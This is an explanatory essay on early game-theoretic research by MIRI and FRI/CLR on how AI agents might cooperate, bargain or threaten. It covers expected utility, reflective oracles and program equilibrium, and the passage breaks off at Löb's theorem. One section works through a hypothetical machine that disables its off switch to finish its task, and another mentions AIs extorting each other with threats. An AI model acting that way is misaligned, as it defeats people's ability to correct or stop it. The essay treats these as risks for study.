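# Multi-agent and bargaining research by early agent foundations and suffering-risk groups

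## Who did this research, and the charge it is used to answer

Multi-agent research in AI safety studies whether powerful AI systems would cooperate, bargain or fight with one another, and what would happen to people in the meantime. Two small non-profit groups studied this early, mostly through pen-and-paper theory. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013. The other is the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which in 2020 became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in London. Their work is relevant to a dispute about what AI safety researchers overlooked.

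Critics say these researchers pictured the future of AI as a single superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that maximizes expected utility. Such a machine gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. In the critics' view, the researchers therefore worked on how to give this one machine the right goals and neglected futures in which many powerful actors coexist.

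In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the field's focus on individual systems to its assumption of "an eventual emergence of a monolithic Artificial General Intelligence", meaning one AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They think general ability might first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that researchers have given this possibility far less attention. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) puts this more bluntly, saying that classic writers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want, "almost always assumed that the resulting AGI will end up in complete control".

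The argument for that assumption supposes that the first general AI can improve its own design, and that each improvement speeds up the next. Its advantage then depends on how long it needs to double its capability, compared with its lead over the nearest rival. With a six-month lead, it gets about 180 doublings before anyone else starts if each takes a day, but only one if each takes six months. A system 180 doublings ahead could sabotage its rivals, for instance by breaking into their computers, and would have nobody left to bargain with. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the classic theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had doubling times of seconds to hours. The essay leans weakly against so fast a process, partly because training a successor model now takes three to six months. But anyone who did expect it had a decent reason to ignore scenarios with many AIs.

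Even this picture includes several actors until one of them wins. In *AI Governance*, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe (2020) points out that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. He treats this as part of what he calls the superintelligence perspective. The charge of neglect is therefore strongest for work on what happens after the race if no one wins outright.

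Dafoe complains mildly that people who worry most about existential risk (extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) often put the superintelligence perspective first. He would like them to also consider an ecology of AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power. These perspectives draw attention to structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI rather than from one malfunctioning system or one malicious user. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, goes further and assigns the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than the misalignment of individual systems.

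The charge combines the idea that the machine maximizes utility with the idea that it is alone. These don't have to go together, since economists have long modeled whole markets of utility maximizers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that the vast majority of safety research is about a single AI system, often with a single human. A handful of counterexamples cannot refute that claim about proportion, but they can refute the stronger claim that the picture of a utility maximizer kept researchers from thinking about several agents at all.

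The reply examined here is to the stronger claim, that researchers neglected interactions between AIs. According to this reply, people who did think of AI as a utility maximizer also wrote about how several such agents would cooperate, bargain and threaten, so there was less neglect than the critics suppose. A different defence would be that a machine that does what its owner wants is worth having whether or not it has rivals, so alignment research keeps its value in a world with many AIs. That may well be right, but it would excuse the neglect rather than show that there was less of it.

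### The two groups

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry lists Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky as its founders, while other accounts describe Yudkowsky as the founder and the Atkinses as the funders. For some years the institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013 and said it would now do only research, having handed its rationality training to another group.

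The research had already started by then. In a March 2013 notice, MIRI (2013) described a workshop on logic, probability and reflection that it had held from 11 to 18 November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. All four later co-authored a paper on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the multi-agent work goes back to the people who started the institute's technical programme.

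The programme itself looks different. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. Their subjects are:

- corrigibility, or whether a machine will let people correct it;
- idealized decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows;
- Vingean reflection, or how a self-improving system can reason reliably about its successors;
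- realistic world-models;
- the learning of human values.

In July 2016 MIRI retitled the overview *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the usual name for this kind of research. According to MIRI's page for it, nobody yet knows how advanced systems will work, so researchers should develop the basic concepts and theory that engineers are most likely to need. None of the six titles mentions a second agent. This supports the critics' charge, at least as it applies to MIRI's announced priorities, and any work on several agents has to be found within the decision theory or outside the agenda.

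MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. By then the institute was focused on persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development.

FRI came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates the group to July 2013, when volunteers did all its work and it spent nothing. In 2014 it spent $28,422. Two Swiss organisations ran its activities in 2015, and their successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), ran it as a project until the end of 2021. The group then became an independent British charity. EAF stopped operating in 2025.

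The group took its new name on 6 March 2020, before it became independent but after it had moved to London and appointed Jesse Clifton as research director. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explains that the staff found the old name "confusing and grandiose" for what they did, and that "institute" is a legally protected word in Britain, which such a small research group could hardly claim. The group's strategy had also shifted towards building a community of s-risk researchers.

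S-risks are "events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far, according to a 2017 definition in the publication list on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) *Research* page. Taken literally, this includes a future in which people settle thousands of planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today, which is probably not what most readers imagine as a worst case. CLR later changed the wording to require that the suffering be significant relative to expected future suffering.

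S-risks explain why a group with this ethical outlook took an interest in how several agents interact. A machine that is indifferent to people has little reason to make anyone suffer, but one trying to extort something from another machine has a reason to threaten what the other most wants to prevent, and it may carry out the threat if the other doesn't give in. FRI's writers thought about such machines much as MIRI's did. In 2016 they expected smarter-than-human AI to be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, and one of their later proposals against threats is for an agent to add an extra goal to its utility function. The reply depends on this similarity, because if FRI had worked with some other picture of AI, its essays would not be evidence of what the utility-maximizer picture led people to neglect.

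Only some of FRI's output was about strategic interaction. Its early publications include essays from 2013 on compromise and on AI arms races, but a great many of the others are about ethics, consciousness and how altruists should set their priorities.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Both groups took their basic tools from game theory, and one game comes up more than any other. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Neither sees the other's choice first, and there is no next round in which to punish or reward it. The numbers are utilities, with A's first:

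| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. If A is unsure and thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from defecting, which is always 1 more. The same is true for B, so two players who maximize expected utility in this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

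A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is one, because a player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this game, since every other cell of the table has at least one cooperator who would gain 1 by defecting.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation gives both players more. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Pareto optimality is a test for waste and has little to do with fairness, so two parties can agree that they want a Pareto optimal outcome and still disagree about which one.

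The case for defection implicitly assumes that *p* stays the same whatever A does. This seems reasonable for two people in separate rooms, but much less so for two computer programs that can read each other's code. If B's code copies A's choice, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the case for defection no longer holds. MIRI's work on cooperating programs starts from cases where this assumption fails.

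The game also shows how harm can occur when nobody intends it. For example, A and B could be two AI companies, where "cooperate" means finishing the safety tests and "defect" means skipping them. If the payoffs really have this shape, which is a hard empirical question, both companies skip the tests, although neither wants an accident and each would prefer that both had finished them. Looking for the company with bad goals would not fix this, but inspections or fines might, because they change the payoffs even if the companies' goals stay the same.

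### The cases and the two questions

Six bodies of work could support the reply:

- programs that cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other's code, with later versions for limited computing power and for programs that simulate each other;
- a machine that acts for several people who disagree;
- bargaining between superintelligent utility maximizers;
- FRI's early essays on arms races, compromise and worst cases;
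- CLR's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems;
- surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, which are proposals for making threats and failed bargains less destructive.

How much each work helps answer the charge depends on two things. The first is whether it models several agents, so that what one should do depends on what the others will do. The second is whether it addresses a risk that arises from the agents' situation and not from the goals of one agent. A work can do one without the other. For example, a proof that two programs will cooperate models two agents, but it may leave out the firms and governments that would have to decide to run such programs, and the pressures on them as they decide.

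## Expected utility as the basis of both single-agent risk arguments and game theory

Economists usually justify the idea that a rational agent maximizes expected utility by citing a theorem from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the book in 1944 and added a proof of the theorem to the second edition in 1947. So the maximizer that critics associate with a lone superintelligence was originally a model of a player in a game with others.

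Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed the theorem because good play often involves chance. In matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if the pennies match while Colin wins if they differ. A player whose choice the other can predict will lose, so each does best to choose at random and must then compare probabilities of winning and losing instead of definite results. When there are more than two possible results, ranking them is not enough to make this comparison. A chess player may prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, but that ranking doesn't determine whether she would take a certain draw over an even chance of winning or losing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted payoffs whose averages would show which option she prefers.

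### How a payoff gets its number

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem is about an agent's preferences between lotteries, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
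- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a chance *p* of A and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance *p* of B and otherwise C.

Continuity is a stronger requirement than it may seem. Airiau and Grandi's lecture slides, *Uncertainty & Decision*, apply it to someone who prefers €10 million to €9 million, and €9 million to nothing. This person must be willing to risk getting nothing for the extra million, if the risk is small enough. Demski explains independence as the rule that replacing a gamble inside a larger gamble with a better one can't make the larger gamble worse.

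The theorem states that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formally prove in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the function exists and is unique up to scale.

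In the chess player's case, the proof starts by assigning a win utility 1 and a loss utility 0. By continuity, she is indifferent between a certain draw and some gamble between a win and a loss. If that gamble has a 70% chance of a win, the draw has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Suppose she is then offered an even chance of a win or a draw. By independence, she can replace the draw with the 70% gamble without making the offer better or worse. She then wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and otherwise loses. Any lottery over the three results reduces in this way to a single chance of winning, which is its expected utility. A line of play that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% has expected utility 0.6, so she should turn it down if she can have a certain draw.

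The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding 5 to every number leaves all her choices the same. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma work the same way. If exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, and being exploited 0, then a player is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of exploiting the other player and a one-third chance of being exploited. Each player's scale is separate, so a payoff of 2 for both doesn't mean that A and B enjoy mutual cooperation equally. This becomes a problem when someone has to add up or divide the utilities of several people.

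### The lone maximizer

The best-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous by default use the same kind of function. In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to become expected-utility maximizers, and that most of these would protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their final goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

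Suppose a machine gets utility 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing, and estimates a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. If disabling the switch guarantees that the machine finishes but takes effort that lowers its utility by 0.02, disabling it has an expected utility of 0.98, so the machine disables it. The details of the task hardly matter, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected the same behaviour from machines with very different goals.

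In symbols, the machine picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, P(*s*) is the probability of each, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. A player in a game can use exactly the same formula, with *s* running over what the other players might do.

The difference is where P(*s*) comes from. In the example, the 10% is a fact about the machine's surroundings, like the chance of a power cut. People make plans too, but the argument assumes that a superintelligence can outthink them well enough to treat their reactions as one more thing to predict. Now suppose a second machine controls the switch and decides whether to use it by working out what the first machine will do. The first machine can't take the probability as given when it chooses, because the probability depends on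 what the second machine expects it to choose.

Writing from outside AI safety, Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes expected utility theory as the foundation of both economics and modern AI, and observes that both fields use game theory when there are several agents. People often violate expected utility theory in experiments, and Naudé thinks AI systems may be closer than people to the perfectly rational agent of economics, although they too have limited time and computing power.

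### Beliefs about someone who is also reasoning

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but Rowena isn't given the probability that Colin will show heads. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to subjective probabilities, which express how strongly an agent believes something. If Rowena believes there is a 60% chance that Colin will show heads, she should show heads, because by her estimate she then has a 60% chance of winning, compared with 40% if she shows tails.

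Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player needs no theory beyond expected utility and should form beliefs about the other players and maximize accordingly. They thought the search for "solution concepts" such as equilibrium confuses how people should play with how they do play. On their view, it also matters little whether a game has two players or many, since either way one player is choosing based on beliefs about the rest. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a 1998 chapter that restates their position, adds that no rule of Bayesian rationality dictates what to believe about other people's choices, and that whether those people are rational, or think you are, is an empirical question.

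The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that Kadane and Larkey disregard important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. By this argument, before settling on 60%, Rowena should ask why a rational Colin, who expects her to be rational, would show heads.

Harsanyi is right that this information can matter, but it often doesn't settle the game. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul discuss a result that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each published in 1984. Suppose rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players can then rule out any strategy that is not best under any belief about what the others will do, and repeat this with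 the remaining strategies until they can rule out nothing more. This eliminates cooperation in the first round in the prisoner's dilemma, but it eliminates nothing in matching pennies. There, Rowena can consistently believe that Colin will probably show heads because he expects tails from her, that he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him, and so on without end.

Reaching a Nash equilibrium therefore requires further assumptions, and Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) gives sufficient ones. It calls a player rational if he maximizes his expected utility given his beliefs. Suppose each of two players knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the probabilities the other assigns to his actions. Then the two players' beliefs about each other's actions, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium.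 Neither player has to randomize, because the probabilities describe each player's uncertainty about what the other will do.

To prove this, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might show heads. He knows her payoffs, her beliefs and that she is rational, so heads must be a best choice for her given those beliefs. The same holds for anything Rowena thinks Colin might do. Now suppose Colin thinks there is a 60% chance that Rowena will show heads. He wants to differ from her, so he will show tails. Rowena knows his belief and that he is rational, so she is sure he will show tails and shows tails too. Colin knows what she believes and can work this out, so he can't have thought that heads was 60% likely. The only beliefs that fit the assumptions are that each player is 50% likely to show heads.

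Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are stronger for three or more players. The players must have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their beliefs about one another's choices must be common knowledge. Otherwise, two players might disagree about what a third will do. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident, but Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that equilibrium is not guaranteed if any one of them is dropped.

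I think — no reader could get these conditions out of the utility axioms alone.

They concern what the players know about one another's beliefs, and such knowledge is hard to obtain. Aumann himself later moved closer to Kadane and Larkey's view. *Rational Expectations in Games* (Aumann and Dreze 2008) starts from the premise that a player's beliefs depend on the real-life context of the game as well as its formal description.

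### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that a contradiction arises when two programs can read each other's code, even though such programs seem ideal for meeting Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, since each can inspect the other's goals and reasoning. Fallenstein and Taylor worked at MIRI, which also funded the research.

Suppose Rowena and Colin are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, each with a copy of the other's code. If Rowena's program is going to show heads, Colin's can predict this and show tails. Rowena's program can predict that in turn and show tails, so it wasn't going to show heads. The same happens if it starts from tails. Neither program can find the answer by running the other, because each run would contain a run of the other and would never finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines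 whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't help, because the players would then be programs with access to the oracle, and it can't in general predict those.

Fallenstein and colleagues replace it with a device that may answer at random. A program can ask the oracle about any program *M* and any threshold *p*, and the question is whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* may itself use the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every program that is sure to finish with a 0 or a 1:

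- if *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1;
- if *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way, with any probabilities.

The oracle avoids paradox because it can give either answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then return the opposite of the answer. If the program returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always return 1. The program must therefore return 1 exactly half the time, with the oracle answering 0 or 1 with equal probability.

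Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that one oracle can do this for all programs at once. They consider an infinite table that lists the probability of each answer the oracle might give and the probability that each program returns 1. Each table determines a set of corrected tables. In a corrected table, the oracle's answer is 1 if the program's probability in the original table is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and either one, with any probabilities, if the two are equal. A program's corrected probability comes from running it for one step and looking up the original table's probability for the resulting state. A table that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. Such a table exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the theorem John Nash used in 1950 to show that games have equilibria. Without the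 freedom to choose any probability at the threshold, the corrected answers would jump from 0 to 1 and the theorem wouldn't apply.

An agent can use the oracle to maximize expected utility without simulating anyone. Let its actions be 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. It describes to the oracle a program that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2,

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of what would happen after each action, and it asks whether this probability is above one half. It then does whatever the oracle answers. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of, say, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.4. The oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

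In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let *q* be the probability that Colin shows heads. Rowena's expected utility is *q* if she shows heads and 1 − *q* if she shows tails, so the formula gives *q*, and she shows heads if *q* is above one half. Colin wants to differ, so for him the formula gives 1 minus the probability that Rowena shows heads. If *q* were above one half, Rowena would always show heads, so Colin would always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. If *q* were below one half, Rowena would always show tails, so Colin would always show heads, which is also a contradiction. So *q* is one half, and by the same reasoning, so is the probability that Rowena shows heads. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the random choices come from the oracle.

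Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. The agents need no special list of players, because each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. The paper is good evidence that the maximizer model can cover several agents, since MIRI's researchers derived classical game theory by adding similar maximizers to a single maximizer's environment.

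They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and both want to avoid a collision. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The robots have the same utility functions in both cases, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. Because they share an oracle, their expectations always match. The theory still assumes equilibrium, but as a property of the oracle.

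The agents also evaluate an action by what it would cause, holding the other agents' choices fixed. They therefore both defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however well they understand each other.

### Agents that have to learn about each other

The 2015 agents know what game they are in and share an oracle that predicts the others. Real agents would have to learn how the others behave. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a known game forever, update their beliefs as they go, and always take the action that is best given those beliefs. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player initially assigns a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. They called this condition a grain of truth.

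The grain of truth condition, that each player gives some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, is surprisingly hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is another strategy of the same type. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. If both players reason this way, neither has considered what the other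 is doing. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than any agent it considers, so it usually can't consider an opponent as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles. They let the players consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the strategies in it. They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are.

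A grain of truth is not always enough if the players don't know the game. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two rounds in three, while the other always shows heads and wins one in three. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both started with a strong belief that any deviation would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough that all the agents converge to an approximate equilibrium, even in a game they didn't know. They still don't learn how the others would react in situations that never come up. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*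 (2016), gives the proofs.

This research continued after its authors had left for other organisations. Leike, now at the AI company Anthropic, and Taylor worked with Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues on *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They solve Kalai and Lehrer's original case, where the players know the game and simply do what is best given their beliefs, and acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution. They also drop the condition, considered necessary in the 2016 paper, that every player knows the others are Bayesian.

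Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The proof also depends heavily on this assumption. An earlier impossibility result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns payoffs shifted by tiny random amounts. In matching pennies, a rational player then almost never finds heads and tails exactly equal in value, so she doesn't randomize, and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this because their framework excludes arbitrary shifts of that kind, and because the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This is mathematically legitimate, but it makes the theorem weak evidence about how real machines would behave.

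They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to follow an equilibrium strategy from the start. For example, someone who has noticed that an opponent at rock, paper, scissors usually plays rock should play paper. Kadane and Larkey would agree with them on this point. The theorem yields Harsanyi's equilibrium only in the long run.

### Does the utility premise fit only one agent?

A 2018 forum post, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, argues that agent foundations research rests on a premise that is wrong except in special cases, such as a world with only one agent. Its main example is the ultimatum game, in which A proposes how to divide $10 between A and B, and neither gets anything if B refuses. Every division of the full $10 is Pareto optimal. According to the post, it is meaningless to ask what two perfectly rational agents would do here. People settle such questions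 with ideas of fairness, which are part of their values. But a utility function is supposed to contain all of an agent's values already, so there should be nothing outside it that could settle the question.

The usual textbook answer is that if B cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer, B prefers $1 to nothing, so A offers $1 and keeps $9. This assumes B can't commit to a strategy beforehand. Suppose B's strategy is to refuse anything under $4, and A knows it. A's best offer is then $4, and B gains nothing by switching to another strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works with $1 or $9 in place of $4. Two programs that choose their strategies in advance and can read each other's code are in a similar situation, and maximization alone doesn't determine which of these divisions they reach.

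One commenter replies that the trouble arises because A's best strategy depends on B's, which depends on A's, and that utility functions have nothing to do with it. Anyone who cares about fairness, the commenter says, can put it into the utility function. This is correct but incomplete. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms place no limits on what an agent can care about. Suppose B values each dollar at 1 but subtracts half of any amount by which A gets more. An offer of $2 is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to B, who refuses it, while an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 2 = 1. If A cares only about money, A offers $3.

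But B could still adopt a strategy of refusing anything under $5, and every division that gives B at least $3 can still be an equilibrium. Fairness has changed the payoffs and narrowed the range of equilibria, but the players still have to coordinate on one. The post's author replies to the commenter that people don't get stuck in the regress because "you can literally just do something", and that whatever makes them do it must lie outside the utility function. That conclusion doesn't follow, because what makes them act could just as well be a belief, a habit or a shared convention. Another commenter makes a similar point, that the outcome also depends on the players' ability to model each other, which doesn't usually count as part of their values.

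The post conflates the claim that utility maximization can describe multiple agents with the claim that this description is enough to predict what they will do. The first claim is true, and the theory was originally used this way. But predicting what multiple agents will do also requires an account of what they believe about each other and which equilibrium they expect, so the second claim is false in general. Proposals such as the Nash bargaining solution fill part of that gap by adding principles for choosing an outcome.

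The critics' charge therefore can't rest on the utility function itself, but there may still be a weaker connection. The off-switch calculation gives a definite answer from a utility function and one probability, and the answer is much the same for a great many goals. With a second machine at the switch, the same premises may give several answers or none. A researcher who wanted firm conclusions from the maximizer picture could get more of them by studying one machine, which may partly explain why so much of the early work was about single machines.

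## Programs that cooperate by proof in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built from reflective oracles defect against each other in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each holds the other's choice fixed while comparing its own options. An older line of research studies open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs and base its choice on their text. Mutual cooperation can be stable in these games, and MIRI showed that the two programs don't have to be copies of each other to cooperate.

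### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so they should both cooperate. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found this argument strange and replaced the people with computer programs to examine it. He took the idea of players who can read each other from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who considered cooperation in this game irrational.

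Howard imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code as data. His MIRROR program cooperates if that code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose the entrants are five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, and each plays every other once. All nine of a defector's opponents defect against it, so it gets 1 from each game and scores 9. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

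Howard writes the program's instructions once and then repeats them in quotation marks. The program checks that its opponent consists of the quoted text followed by the same text in quotation marks. This lets it recognize an exact copy of itself without the quotation having to contain itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Programmers call code that reproduces itself by this kind of trick a "quine." Just before his article was printed, Howard discovered that the economist Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

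Tennenholtz named the idea and developed a general theory of it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. If both players submit the copy-matching program, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair of copy-matching programs is a program equilibrium.

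Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs that some pair of independently randomized strategies would produce, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to, which is 1 in this game. For example, suppose B always cooperates and A cooperates 60% of the time. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and B's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Both players can submit one program that assigns them these roles and defects against any other text. B would like better terms but can't get them by switching, because any other program gets at most 1. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine its terms, and two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

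Copy-matching is also fragile. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of his program would create a new type, which would cooperate with its own copies and defect against the original. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) call all copy-matching programs CliqueBots. They point out that Howard wrote his in BASIC while McAfee used a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

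There are partial remedies. Howard suggested comparing only the code that plays the prisoner's dilemma, and Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, extended his program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. A programmer could also supply a list of acceptable opponents. But someone still has to decide in advance which programs are similar enough or belong on the list.

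A cruder remedy is to cooperate with any program that contains a certain string of characters, which serves as a password. In AXRP's podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entrants did this. Filan doubts that the strategy makes sense on reflection, and an opponent could include the string and defect anyway. Howard had described the same weakness in biology. A gene might give its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and make them generous to others with the label, but a mutant could then grow the beard without being generous. CliqueBot avoids this weakness because its label is its entire program, but hardly any opponent has that label.

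If two programs each run the other's code to see what it does, neither ever finishes, as with Rowena's and Colin's programs in matching pennies. A time limit forces an answer, but not necessarily a good one. Howard found that simulation works if only one program attempts it. A program on a much faster computer can predict its opponent's move and copy it, so the slower program does best to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, later found a way for two programs to simulate each other without running forever.

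In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) avoid simulation by looking for fixed points, which are combinations of actions that satisfy every program's conditions at once. LaVictoire and colleagues object that there are often several fixed points or none. If each of two programs cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points.

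### Löb's theorem

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, had programs reason about each other instead. Two programs each search for a proof that they will both act the same way, and cooperate if they find one. He thought they would cooperate even if humans had written one and extraterrestrials the other. He offered only a tentative proof, warning that he had studied the relevant logic for four days.

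The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to stronger systems. PA can express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Write PA ⊢ φ if PA proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the arithmetical statement that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

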